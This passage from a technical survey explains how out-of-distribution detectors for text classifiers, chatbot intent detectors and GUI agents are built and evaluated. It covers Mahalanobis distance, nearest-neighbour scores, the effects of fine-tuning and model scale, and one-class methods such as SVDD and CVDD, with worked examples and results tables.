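where $y_i$ is how far the request lies from the average for intent $c$ along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the normal data in that direction. Unknown requests stood out in the directions after the 150th, where known ones barely vary. These directions play the role of the second coordinate in the example above, where a small displacement counts for a lot because the variance is 0.04. Ordinary straight-line distance gives them no extra weight, and it did far worse. The pattern did not appear in RoBERTa before fine-tuning.

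A version of the distance that ignores the intents and uses one average for all the data did about as well and needed fewer training requests. So the intent labels mattered more for fine-tuning the network than for computing the distance.

### Requests close to a known intent

Mislabelled data caused the worst errors on CLINC150. For example, the dataset labels "give me the weather forecast for today" as unknown, although one of the intents is about the weather and an operator would want the chatbot to accept the request.

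Other errors were real mistakes by the detector. CLINC150 has an intent for sending text messages, and the detector accepted "read my friend's text message", which the chatbot could not do. It also matched a question about an actress's age to the intent for asking how old the chatbot is. The detector had the same difficulty on SNIPS when one of two similar intents, searching for film screenings and searching for creative works, was known and the other was held out.

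This probably happens because no known intent involves reading messages, so the network never learns to separate "read" from "send", and both requests land near the same average. The same reasoning explains why a car-and-truck classifier labels a dog "truck". Podolskiy and colleagues say the method's greatest challenge is distinguishing similar requests when the chatbot can handle one but not the other.

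### Too few examples to measure the spread

Estimating the covariance matrix takes a lot of data, but a company setting up a new chatbot may have only a handful of sample requests per intent. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) tested this case with five requests per intent in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*. With ROSTD's 12 intents, this gives 60 vectors of 768 numbers each, which can vary in at most 59 directions. The estimated variance is zero in all the others, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse.

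The usual workaround, a pseudoinverse, gives no weight to directions in which the estimated variance is zero. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the sample contained only points on the horizontal axis, so that the estimated variances are 4 and 0. The pseudoinverse then ignores the second coordinate, and the anomaly (0, 1) gets a distance of 0, the same as the average itself.

Talur and colleagues tried several fixes, including "shrinkage", which mixes the estimated matrix with a small amount of equal variance in every direction:

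$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\bar{\lambda}\, I$$

Here $\bar\lambda$ is the average variance over all directions, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ is 0.1. In the example, the average variance is 2, so the variances become 3.8 and 0.2. The squared distance is then 5 for the point (0, 1) and about 1.05 for (2, 0), so (0, 1) is again correctly ranked as farther away.

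With five examples per intent, the AUROCs, averaged over 20 random draws of the examples, were:

| Dataset | Confidence | Mahalanobis, pseudoinverse | Mahalanobis, shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 12 intents | 92.1 | 85.1 | 94.4 |
| SNIPS | 89.3 | 76.6 | 90.2 |
| CLINC150 | 94.1 | 94.3 | 94.8 |

Results on CLINC150 degrade least because its 150 intents give 750 examples even at five per intent. On SNIPS, shrinkage's lead over softmax confidence is well within the variation between draws, so softmax confidence is a reasonable choice with this little data.

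Talur and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa on the 60 ROSTD requests, but computed the covariance from about 30,000 requests. The AUROC rose to 98.9%, so five examples per intent were enough to learn a good representation but too few to estimate its covariance. Most of the gain came from the first 400 or so requests. The requests used for the covariance must be real in-domain requests, which a new chatbot lacks.

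Keeping only the variance of each coordinate and ignoring correlations worked almost as well as shrinkage. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) uses this simpler distance but gives each intent several centres, each with its own radius, and accepts a request that falls within the radius of at least one centre. This suits intents that people express in several quite different ways, for which a single average might be far from any actual request.

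### Why the choice of layer matters

Mahalanobis distance does not depend on the units of the coordinates. Multiplying the second coordinate of the example by 10 moves (0, 1) to (0, 10) and raises the variance from 0.04 to 4, and $10^2/4$ is still 25. The same holds for any invertible linear map $A$, since the covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^T$ and the two copies of $A$ cancel:

$$(Av-A\mu)^T(A\Sigma A^T)^{-1}(Av-A\mu) = (v-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu)$$

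A nonlinear map can change how points rank when low density is taken as a sign of anomaly. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022), a particle physics paper, illustrates this with a standard normal variable $x$ and the map $y = e^{-x}$. The density of $x$ is about 0.40 at $x = 0$ and 0.054 at $x = 2$, so $x = 2$ looks more anomalous. Because the map compresses some regions and stretches others, the density of $y$ is the density of $x$ divided by $y$. The two points map to $y = 1$ and $y \approx 0.135$, where the density of $y$ is 0.40 in both cases. The map is invertible, so no information is lost, but density no longer marks $x = 2$ as the more anomalous point.

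Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove a much stronger result, that for practically any distribution and any desired ranking of points, some invertible map gives the points densities in that order. Even someone who knew the exact density would therefore need a reason to prefer one set of coordinates over another. A ratio of two densities avoids this problem, because the stretching factor from a change of coordinates appears in both and cancels, but it requires the same assumption about anomalies as the likelihood ratio.

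Each layer of a transformer is a nonlinear map, so Gaussians fitted at different layers can rank texts quite differently. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this with a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on film-review sentences from SST-2, using posts from 20 Newsgroups as anomalies. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 90.5% on the last-layer vector of the special token at the start of the text, which is the vector normally used for classification. Averaging the last layer's vectors over all tokens raised the AUROC to 93.2%, and averaging over all layers as well raised it to 99.99%.

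Averaging over all layers mostly helped detect background shifts. With SST-2 as normal data and IMDB reviews as anomalies, it raised the AUROC from 69.9% to 97.6%. On CLINC150, where known and unknown requests have the same style, the AUROC rose only from 97.6% to 97.9%. The earlier layers probably retain more of the background information that fine-tuning erodes. Detecting unknown requests that are close to a known intent still needs work.

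### The same contest on news topics and on agents

Later comparisons outside chatbots have also mostly favoured hidden representations, by margins that depend heavily on the data. In *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa, to sort AG News articles into four topics, then tested it on business reviews (Yelp), film reviews (IMDB), short texts labelled by emotion, and encyclopedia entries (DBPedia).

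Their own method uses the network's output. The network predicts a length and a direction, and the direction should be a vector of length one. When a text falls between two classes, the predicted direction tends to be an average of the two, such as (0.5, 0.5), whose length is 0.71. The score measures how far this length falls below one, so like softmax confidence it mainly detects uncertainty between classes. They did not test plain Mahalanobis distance on text, but they included NUQ, which scores a text by density and similarity among the hidden representations.

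| Anomalies | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, hyperspherical | AUROC, NUQ | FPR95, confidence | FPR95, NUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 90.2 | 92.3 | 97.0 | 32.6 | 6.0 |
| IMDB | 87.5 | 93.4 | 97.2 | 34.6 | 5.2 |
| Emotion | 97.2 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 13.7 | 5.3 |
| DBPedia | 88.1 | 91.8 | 96.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 |

NUQ clearly outperforms confidence on three of the four datasets. On the emotion texts, their AUROCs are nearly equal, but confidence makes more than twice as many errors at the 95% threshold. All four datasets are far from news in style, which favours any score that retains background information. Choi and colleagues tested plain Mahalanobis distance on images, and the result depended on how similar the anomalies were to the normal classes. On two sets of similar images, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 84.9%, against 87.0% and 86.5% for confidence. On photographs of house numbers,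 which look nothing like the normal classes, it had an AUROC of 94.3%, against 88.8% for confidence.

Softmax confidence did much worse on agents that operate graphical interfaces. These agents take a screenshot and an instruction and output an action, such as a click at a given position. In *GEM*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, which takes both images and text, on data from more than 70 Android apps. They used four other smartphone datasets, two desktop datasets and two web browser datasets as anomalies. They compared softmax confidence, measured as the probability of the most likely output sequence, with straight-line distance from the average hidden representation.

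| Score | AUROC, smartphone | AUROC, computer | AUROC, web browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 67.1 | 57.5 | 57.4 |
| Distance, last layer | 50.9 | 64.3 | 67.5 |
| Distance, best layer | 76.1 | 89.7 | 89.8 |

An agent's output is a short command in a fixed format, and "click here" looks much the same whether or not the agent knows the app, which is probably why confidence in the output carries little information. The gap between the last and the best layer is another example of the dependence on coordinates. The ninth of the 28 layers was the best on half of the datasets. Wu and colleagues picked the best layer by its AUROC on held-out data, which requires examples of the anomalies, so an operator without them could not count on the best-layer figures. Averaging Mahalanobis distances over all layers did little better than chance, at 54% to 60%.

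GEM uses an encoder layer, which processes the input before the model starts working out an action. It measures each training input's straight-line distance from the overall average, then fits a mixture of bell curves to these distances. It accepts an input whose distance is within three standard deviations of the centre of any curve. For example, if the curves are centred on 10 and 14, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, GEM accepts distances from 8.5 to 11.5 and from 12.5 to 15.5, and rejects 5 and 12. GEM can therefore flag an input for being too close to the average, which a single upper cut-off on distance would never do.

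GEM classified 98.2% of inputs correctly on average over the eight datasets, against 74.5% for the best competing method on each, and it was right every time on five of them. The perfect scores call for caution, because screenshots collected by different teams may differ in resolution or layout, and those differences alone could reveal which dataset a screenshot came from. GEM's accuracy also depended heavily on the underlying model. On smartphone data, it was above 93% with five of the nine models that Wu and colleagues tried and below 34% with the other four. Two of those four had already been trained on most of the smartphone datasets, so the data were not OOD for them. The other two process images more coarsely.

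Wu and colleagues had the agent send GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, any input that GEM flagged. On a mix of familiar and unfamiliar smartphone tasks, this raised the share of correct actions from 49.4% to 58.8%. Within the familiar data, however, distance from the average predicted the agent's mistakes poorly. The agent tended to do better on inputs farther from the average, perhaps because unusual screens are harder to confuse with one another.

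## Unseen topics from the same news site, before and after fine-tuning

Podolskiy and colleagues found that known chatbot requests formed tight clusters in RoBERTa only after fine-tuning, which suggests that a distance-based detector needs a fine-tuned network. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) tested this in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* by computing the same distance scores on RoBERTa with and without fine-tuning. The pretrained model separated texts from different datasets almost perfectly, but when normal and anomalous articles came from the same news site, its Mahalanobis distances separated them barely better than chance.

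Uppaal and colleagues' work predates most of today's language models, and the version of RoBERTa they used has only about 125 million parameters. They represented each text by the second-to-last layer's vector for the special token at the start. Averaging the vectors of all tokens instead made almost no difference.

### Distance to the nearest normal text

Mahalanobis distance assumes that normal texts follow a bell curve around each class average. The k-nearest-neighbour score needs no such assumption. It scales every vector to length one, $z = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, where $h(x)$ is the hidden representation of the text $x$. It then takes the distance from the new text to the $k$-th closest normal text, $z_{(k)}$:

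$$s_k(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

A large distance means that few normal texts lie nearby, so the score roughly measures low density. The vectors have length one, so the distance between two of them depends only on the angle $\theta$ between them, and its square is $2 - 2\cos\theta$.

Suppose four normal texts on two topics point at 0°, 10°, 80° and 90° on a circle. With $k = 1$, a new text at 5° scores 0.09, while one at 45°, which is 35° from its nearest neighbour, scores 0.60. A detector that used straight-line distance from the average of the four normal vectors would get the order wrong, because that average also points at 45°. The distance would be 0.24 for the text at 45° and 0.64 for the text at 5°.

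Uppaal and colleagues found that $k = 1$ worked best throughout. In fine-tuned models, the score continued to work well until $k$ reached the number of training texts per class, which is 400 to 600 for 20 Newsgroups. Beyond that, even a normal text's $k$-th neighbour belongs to another class, so normal and anomalous texts get similar distances.

### Other datasets against other topics

For most of their tests, Uppaal and colleagues used 20 Newsgroups as the normal data and seven other datasets as anomalies. They also paired IMDB with SST-2 to test a background shift. For the hardest test, they split the HuffPost categories into two groups and treated one as normal. They kept near-duplicates such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture" in the same group, which avoids some of the overlap in Arora and colleagues' HuffPost test.

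They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the normal data in three ways, each for ten epochs (passes through the data). The first used the standard classification loss, the second used the same loss after extra pretraining on the normal texts, and the third added a contrastive loss, which pulls texts of the same class together and pushes texts of different classes apart. The table gives AUROCs in percent for the pretrained model and the contrastive version, which was the best of the three on RTE and the worst on SST-2.

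| Normal data | Anomalies | Mahalanobis, pretrained | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbour, pretrained | Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 100.0 | 95.2 | 100.0 | 92.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 99.0 | 97.0 | 98.8 | 95.8 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 99.6 | 86.5 | 96.7 | 83.8 |
| HuffPost, some categories | HuffPost, other categories | 55.0 | 87.7 | 81.6 | 92.5 |

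Fine-tuning made both scores worse in the first three rows and better in the last. The difference is clearer in FPR95, which here is the share of anomalies that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of normal texts. With Mahalanobis distance, the fine-tuned model let through 24.8% of the RTE texts and the pretrained model let through none. On HuffPost, the pretrained model let through 93.9% of the articles from unseen categories, close to the 95% that guessing would let through. Fine-tuning cut this to 46.7%.

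The perfect scores warrant the same caution as perplexity's near-perfect ones. Newsgroup posts are long and informal, while RTE consists of pairs of short, edited sentences, so a detector can tell them apart without recognizing their topics. The pretrained model also scored 100% with HuffPost articles as anomalies against newsgroup posts. Both collections cover politics, religion and sport, so the model probably detected differences in source more than in topic.

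On the HuffPost split, the nearest-neighbour score did much better than Mahalanobis distance before fine-tuning, probably because a text has to be similar to only one normal article to count as normal, while Mahalanobis distance summarises each category by its average and a spread shared across categories. After fine-tuning, both beat softmax confidence, which reached 82.1%.

### One cloud per source, then one cluster per class

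Uppaal and colleagues explain the two results by how the texts are arranged before and after fine-tuning. In the pretrained model, the averages of the normal HuffPost categories were only 3.1° apart, while a typical article was 9.2° from its own category's average. The categories therefore overlapped almost completely, and articles from the unseen categories fell among them. After one epoch of fine-tuning with the standard loss, the averages were 88.7° apart, and a typical article was 33.9° from its own category's average.

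Before fine-tuning, unseen articles lay 0.14° farther from the nearest category average than known ones did. After the first epoch, they lay 12.2° farther. A fine-tuned model has no cluster for an unseen topic, so an article on that topic tends to land between the clusters of the topics it most resembles, where a distance score can detect it.

The same process causes the damage on other datasets. Fine-tuning on newsgroup labels trains the network to separate the newsgroups, and differences that do not help predict the labels, such as that between a forum post and a sentence pair, can shrink. An RTE sentence pair about a war, which is far from every newsgroup post in the pretrained model's representations, then moves towards the posts about politics. This fits the earlier finding that sentence length and disturbed word order become harder to read from the hidden representations as fine-tuning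 continues.

Most of the loss in detection performance can come after the classifier has stopped improving. With IMDB as the normal data, accuracy was 93.8% after one epoch of standard fine-tuning and 93.9% after ten, while the Mahalanobis AUROC against SST-2 fell from 95.1% to 89.3%. Uppaal and colleagues therefore recommend stopping early. On HuffPost, though, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 89.0% between the first and tenth epochs, so stopping early would have left a much less accurate classifier. The nearest-neighbour AUROC there stayed at about 92.5%, so a single epoch had already produced the benefit for detection.

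Training only a new classification layer on top of a frozen RoBERTa preserves the pretrained representations, but this reached only 61% accuracy on 20 Newsgroups after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning. An operator can instead run both versions of the model, using the fine-tuned one to classify texts and the pretrained one to catch texts from other sources.

### Larger models without fine-tuning

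Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on LLaMA, Meta's family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* Without fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of at least 99.1% at every model size when the anomalies came from other datasets. For near OOD, they tested the banking and travel intents of CLINC150 separately and treated half of the intents in each as normal. The figures below are for Mahalanobis distance. FPR95 is again the share of anomalies that pass.

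| Intents | Measure | 7B, pretrained | 65B, pretrained | 7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | AUROC | 89.6 | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| Banking | FPR95 | 56.8 | 25.5 | 23.1 |
| Travel | AUROC | 89.5 | 95.9 | 98.0 |
| Travel | FPR95 | 68.0 | 18.2 | 4.5 |

On near OOD, using a model nine times larger had roughly the same effect as fine-tuning the small one. As model size increased, the banking AUROC stayed around 90% up to 30 billion parameters and only then jumped.

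Fine-tuning also did less harm in LLaMA than in RoBERTa. Liu and colleagues mostly trained LLaMA to write out the class name as text, which is close to its pretraining task. When they replaced the output layer with a classifier instead, the distance scores worsened during training, as in RoBERTa. The classes also formed clusters in the model trained to write class names, but texts from other datasets stayed clearly apart from them.

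They attribute part of LLaMA's advantage to how widely its vectors spread. The average cosine between the vectors of two CLINC150 requests was 0.999 in a large RoBERTa (an angle of about 2.4°) and 0.47 in LLaMA (about 62°). After fine-tuning on the banking intents, the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance was 82.1% with RoBERTa and 95.8% with LLaMA. RoBERTa misclassified most questions such as "what are my bills this month" as requests for an account balance. LLaMA usually avoided this mistake, but still made it when the wording was closer to a balance request, as in "what is the balance on my bills".

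In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested newer models without labels. They averaged each text's token vectors and measured the Mahalanobis distance from a single mean of all the normal data. On CLINC150, the AUROC was 79.1% with BERT, 85.6% with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 90.3% with the 4-billion-parameter version. They conclude that frozen modern models rival methods that use labels and fine-tuning. That holds for CLINC150 against the BERT-based methods they list, the best of which scored 82.1%, but Podolskiy and colleagues had already reached 98.4% by fine-tuning RoBERTa with the dataset's intent labels.

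Size did not help with texts from other sources. With film-review sentences as normal data, BERT scored 96.5% and the largest Qwen3 95.1%.

Barkley and colleagues also trained a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove added noise, on the normal representations. Its score depends on how steeply the density changes around a text and how sharply it curves there. With BERT, the diffusion score was 2.4 points better than Mahalanobis distance on CLINC150 and 16.3 points worse on the film reviews. With the largest Qwen3, the two were within 0.3 points on both datasets, so the simpler method did about as well once the representations were good enough. The diffusion score adds about 5 milliseconds and needs only the hidden representations of the prompt, so a chatbot could reject a request before it starts to answer.

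### Why a new class can be invisible

Li and colleagues argue that better scores cannot fully solve the problem, because hidden representations and softmax confidence do not measure what an operator wants to know. Their experiments are almost all on images. In the earlier example of a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, the representations of dogs fell almost entirely among those of cats, which explains Mahalanobis distance's AUROC of 53.7%.

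To measure how often this happens at scale, Li and colleagues built an oracle for each of four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Each oracle was a linear classifier trained on the network's hidden representations. Even the oracles could not fully separate ImageNet from a set of photographs of other categories. Li and colleagues treat the shortfall from 100% as an error that no detector using those representations can avoid. The shortfall was still above 5 points for the largest model they tried, which had learned from internet-scale data.

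That reading is a little too strong, because a linear classifier can miss a difference that a curved boundary would catch. On HuffPost, Arora and colleagues' oracle even did worse than softmax confidence.

A detector can miss an anomaly even when the representations contain the difference. Suppose a representation has many independent coordinates, each with variance 1 in normal texts, and the anomalies differ only by a shift of four standard deviations in one of them. Squared distance in that coordinate alone has an AUROC of 99.5%. Summed over 10 coordinates, the AUROC is about 95%. Over 768 coordinates, as in the smaller RoBERTa, it is about 61%, because chance variation in the other 767 hides the shift.

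Li and colleagues measured this cost by finding the main directions of variation in the normal and OOD images together and keeping the 32, 64, 128 or 256 that gave the best AUROC. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But choosing the directions requires examples of the anomalies, and the directions that helped most with one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on two others. In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026), the best weighting of an image network's layers also depended on the OOD set used to choose it, favouring shallow layers for one kind of medical image, intermediate layers for another and deeper ones for ImageNet.

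A more accurate model of the normal data does not necessarily help either. In an example from Li and colleagues, normal data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalies one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring points by the exact density of the normal data gives an AUROC of about 85%, because the score also flags normal points far to the left. A badly wrong model centred far to the left gives about 92%, because it ranks points by how far right they are, and the anomalies lie to the right of the normal data.

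They saw the same on a real network. They started from the covariance matrix that Mahalanobis distance uses and gradually blended it towards equal variance in every direction. As they did, the model fitted the normal images less well, but detection of the unfamiliar categories steadily improved. Podolskiy and colleagues had found the reverse on CLINC150, where Euclidean distance did far worse than Mahalanobis distance.

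Softmax confidence can be low for a normal input that fits two classes, such as an article about a senator's wedding, which fits both "Politics" and "Weddings". Li and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs that show objects from several categories. Scores based on the classifier's output distinguished these from photographs of unknown categories with an AUROC of only about 60%. Conversely, networks were often confident about close-up pictures of striped textures, which belong to no category. Across 14 image networks and three sets of unfamiliar images, softmax confidence accepted 66.5% of anomalies on average when it accepted 95% of normal images.

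A network with an extra class for "anything else", trained on examples, can miss new inputs that resemble its known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network then recognised bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) partly answers the argument, also using images. A classifier computes its score for a class from the part of the hidden representation that lies along that class's weight vector, and ignores the rest. Yang, Kim and Bahk found that within a class, the ignored parts of normal images tend to point in a common direction, which those of OOD images usually do not share. Adding this signal to the energy score raised the average AUROC over five set-ups from 80.6% to 84.9%. They also found that the nearest-neighbour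 score can fail badly with few reference images. On one network it fell from 77.8% with the full training set to 44.8% with about 13 images per class. They attribute this to hubness, where a few points in a space with many dimensions tend to become the nearest neighbours of very many others, which can make an anomaly look close to normal data. Their own method does worse than the energy score alone when the unfamiliar categories are very similar to the known ones, scoring 77.4% against 79.2% on one such pair.

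### How far the argument applies to text

The only text experiment by Li and colleagues is the BART test mentioned earlier, which covers only scores computed from the classifier's output. The normal data were MNLI, and the anomalies came from two other sentence-pair datasets, SNLI and QNLI, the second of which is built from questions and encyclopedia text. With the threshold set to accept 95% of MNLI, the four scores missed 95% to 96% of SNLI, about as many as guessing would, and 83% to 88% of QNLI. SNLI has the same three labels as MNLI, so the classifier may have been confident and right. The results support the point that confidence does not measure whether a text belongs to the normal data, but the experiment does not test the argument about hidden representations on text.

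The HuffPost results are mixed evidence for that part of the argument. Features that RoBERTa learned for sorting known topics also helped detect unseen ones, raising the nearest-neighbour AUROC to 92.5%. Labels on a large set of news topics probably make a network learn much of what distinguishes news topics in general, while three classes of photographs cannot do the same for images. But 46.5% of the unseen articles still passed as known topics at the usual threshold, and the bill and balance questions are a direct example of the overlap.

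Saghir ran the closest text counterpart of the oracle test, using nine numbers that summarise how a text's representation changes across the layers of Qwen3-0.6B. The normal data were ordinary tweets and the anomalies were hateful ones, all matched for length. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples had an AUROC of 64.4%, so the representations carried some information about the difference. Mahalanobis distance on the same nine numbers had an AUROC of 44.4%, so it tended to rank hateful tweets as less anomalous than ordinary ones. With ironic tweets as anomalies, the classifier had 61.4% and Mahalanobis distance had 43.5%.

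The reversal happens because a group's average squared distance from the normal centre equals the squared distance between the two centres plus the group's total variance around its own centre. If normal texts have variance 1 in each of nine uncorrelated features, their average squared distance is 9, all from variance. A group of anomalies centred one unit away, with variance 0.6 in each feature, has an average of $1 + 9 \times 0.6 = 6.4$, so the anomalies are typically closer to the normal centre than normal texts are. In Saghir's data, the hateful tweets had a more distant centre and a tighter spread.

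Saghir then changed the spread of the anomalies, but not their centre, to match that of the normal texts. The AUROC rose from 44.4% to 54.5% on the hateful tweets but fell from 74.2% to 63.6% on spam messages, whose spread had been wider than that of the normal texts. Reversing the score would also improve the detection of hateful tweets but ruin the detection of spam, so an operator would need to know in advance which kind of anomaly to expect.

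## One-class methods on text embeddings when one topic is normal

Many of the detectors above use networks fine-tuned to classify known topics or intents, which requires labels within the normal data. One-class methods use only a set of normal texts. To test one, researchers usually take a corpus labelled by topic, fit the detector on one class, and score held-out texts from every class, treating the other classes as anomalies. Ruff, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues (2019) ran this test on 20 Newsgroups in *Self-Attentive, Multi-Context One-Class Classification for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection on Text*, using each of six subject groups in turn as the normal class. A detector fitted on posts about religion, for example, should give higher anomaly scores to posts about computers or sport than to other posts about religion. Once the normal class is chosen, the labels are used only to compute the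 AUROC.

### The one-class SVM

The one-class support vector machine (SVM), a method from 1999, looks for a direction $w$ along which normal texts score high. A fixed map $\phi$ first transforms each text's vector $x$, and the text counts as normal if $w \cdot \phi(x)$ is at least a threshold $\rho$. For $n$ normal texts, the method solves

$$\min_{w,\,\rho,\,\xi}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 - \rho + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\cdot\phi(x_i) \ge \rho - \xi_i,\;\; \xi_i \ge 0$$

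The slack $\xi_i$ is the amount by which text $i$ falls short of the threshold, and it is zero for texts that reach it. The boundary lies at distance $\rho/\lVert w\rVert$ from the origin, so a larger $\rho$ and a smaller $\lVert w\rVert$ move it outwards, close to the normal data. The last term penalizes normal texts left on the wrong side of the boundary.

The operator chooses $\nu$, a number between 0 and 1 that is roughly the share of normal training texts they are willing to leave below the threshold. If $w$ is held fixed and $\rho$ is raised slightly, the term $-\rho$ falls by that amount, while each text below the threshold adds back $1/(\nu n)$ of it. Raising the threshold therefore lowers the objective as long as fewer than $\nu n$ texts lie below it. With 1,000 normal texts and $\nu = 0.05$, that limit is 50 texts.

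The best $w$ turns out to be a weighted sum of the training texts, so the decision function needs only the similarity $k(x_i, x) = \phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x)$ between a new text and each training text:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\, k(x_i, x) - \rho\right), \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le \frac{1}{\nu n}, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

A common choice of similarity is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x, y) = e^{-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2}$, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 with distance. At $\nu = 1$, every weight must equal $1/n$, so the score is the average similarity to all the normal texts, a standard estimate of density. Here too, then, one-class and density-based methods are closely related. At small $\nu$, most of the weight is on a few texts near the edge of the data.

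Under the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,x) = 1$, so every $\phi(x)$ has length one and the normal texts lie on a patch of a sphere. Cutting off that patch with a flat boundary is the same as enclosing it in a ball. Support Vector Data Description (SVDD) finds the smallest ball that holds most of the normal data.

### Deep SVDD and the constant network

Deep SVDD keeps the ball but trains the network that produces the vectors. It fixes a centre $c$ and adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to bring the normal texts close to it:

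$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \phi_\theta(x_i) - c\rVert^2$$

The anomaly score of a new text is its squared distance to $c$. A network can reach zero loss while ignoring its input. If the last layer computes $Wh(x) + b$, setting $W = 0$ and $b = c$ maps every text to $c$, so every anomaly also scores zero. The usual safeguards are to remove $b$ and to fix $c$ away from the origin before training, which rules out this solution.

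Even if the network doesn't collapse fully, a falling loss doesn't imply better detection. A network that moves every output nine-tenths of the way to the centre cuts the loss a hundredfold but leaves the order of the scores unchanged. It may also shrink the differences that would have marked an anomaly, because the training data contain no anomalies that would require it to preserve them.

### An anomaly in the middle of the normal data

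Suppose twelve normal texts have two-dimensional vectors spaced evenly on a circle of radius 10, so that each is 5.18 from its nearest neighbours. A class with many subtopics might look like this, such as the recreation posts in 20 Newsgroups, which cover cars, motorcycles, baseball and hockey. An anomalous text falls at the centre of the circle.

The smallest ball around the twelve normal texts has the same centre. The anomaly is at distance 0 from it and every normal text is at distance 10, so SVDD ranks the anomaly as the most normal text. The anomaly's nearest-neighbour score is 10. A new normal text on the circle is always within 2.61 of one of the twelve, so it scores much lower.

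Whether a one-class SVM ranks the anomaly correctly depends on the width of its kernel. By symmetry, all twelve weights are equal, so the SVM scores a text by its average similarity to the normal texts. With $\gamma = 0.001$, similarity drops to one half at a distance of about 26, which is wider than the whole circle. The average similarity is then 0.90 for the anomaly and 0.83 for a normal text, so the SVM makes the same mistake as the ball. With $\gamma = 0.02$, similarity halves at about 5.9, and the SVM ranks the two correctly, with averages of 0.14 for the anomaly and 0.21 for a normal text. Without examples of anomalies, an operator can't check which width is better.

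Deep SVDD could also solve the problem by learning to output each point's distance from the origin, which would map every normal text to 10 and the anomaly to 0. But a network that outputs 10 for every input also has zero loss, so the training objective does not favor the network that separates the anomaly.

### CVDD's attention-based centres

In 2019, one-class methods for text still mostly worked on word counts. Ruff and colleagues designed Context Vector Data Description (CVDD) to use pretrained word vectors and several centres instead of one. Each of its $r$ attention heads gives every word in a text a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and averages the word vectors accordingly into a vector $m_k$. Each head also has its own centre $c_k$, and the anomaly score is the average cosine distance between the two:

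$$s(x) = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r}\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \cos(c_k, m_k(x))\bigr)$$

Training adjusts the centres and the attention weights so that normal texts score low. A penalty keeps the centres nearly orthogonal so that they cover different themes. The model cannot easily collapse because the word vectors stay fixed and $m_k$ has to be an average of them. It could still collapse if every training text contained the same word, such as one from an email header, because a head could then put all its weight on that word.

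On IMDB film reviews, the heads learned themes without any labels. The words with the most weight were "great" and "excellent" for one head, "awful" and "inept" for another, and "plot" and "characters" for a third. The review with the highest anomaly score repeats the same phrase many times. Such text tends to have very low perplexity, so it looks ordinary by that measure.

The table gives AUROCs on 20 Newsgroups with GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors from 2014. The SVM takes the plain average of a text's word vectors as input.

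| Normal class | One-class SVM | CVDD, 3 heads | CVDD, best single head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 82.0 | 70.9 | 86.6 |
| Recreation | 73.2 | 50.8 | 68.9 |
| Science | 60.6 | 56.7 | 61.0 |
| For sale | 61.8 | 75.1 | 83.8 |
| Politics | 72.5 | 62.9 | 75.4 |
| Religion | 78.2 | 76.3 | 87.3 |

CVDD did worse than the SVM on five of the six classes. CVDD's best single head looks much better, but finding it requires labelled anomalies. The SVM's figures also benefit somewhat from such labels, since they are the best over four values of $\nu$. On seven categories of Reuters news, the two methods were roughly equal.

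Averaging over the heads may be part of the problem. If each of the twelve points on the circle were a centre, the average distance to all the centres would be 10 from the middle and 12.7 from a point on the circle, so the anomaly in the middle would still look the most normal. The distance to the nearest centre would rank them correctly, at 10 from the middle and 0 from a point on the circle. CVDD differs somewhat because each head builds its own vector of the text, but a text still has to match every head to get a low score.

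### Embeddings against detectors in Text-ADBench

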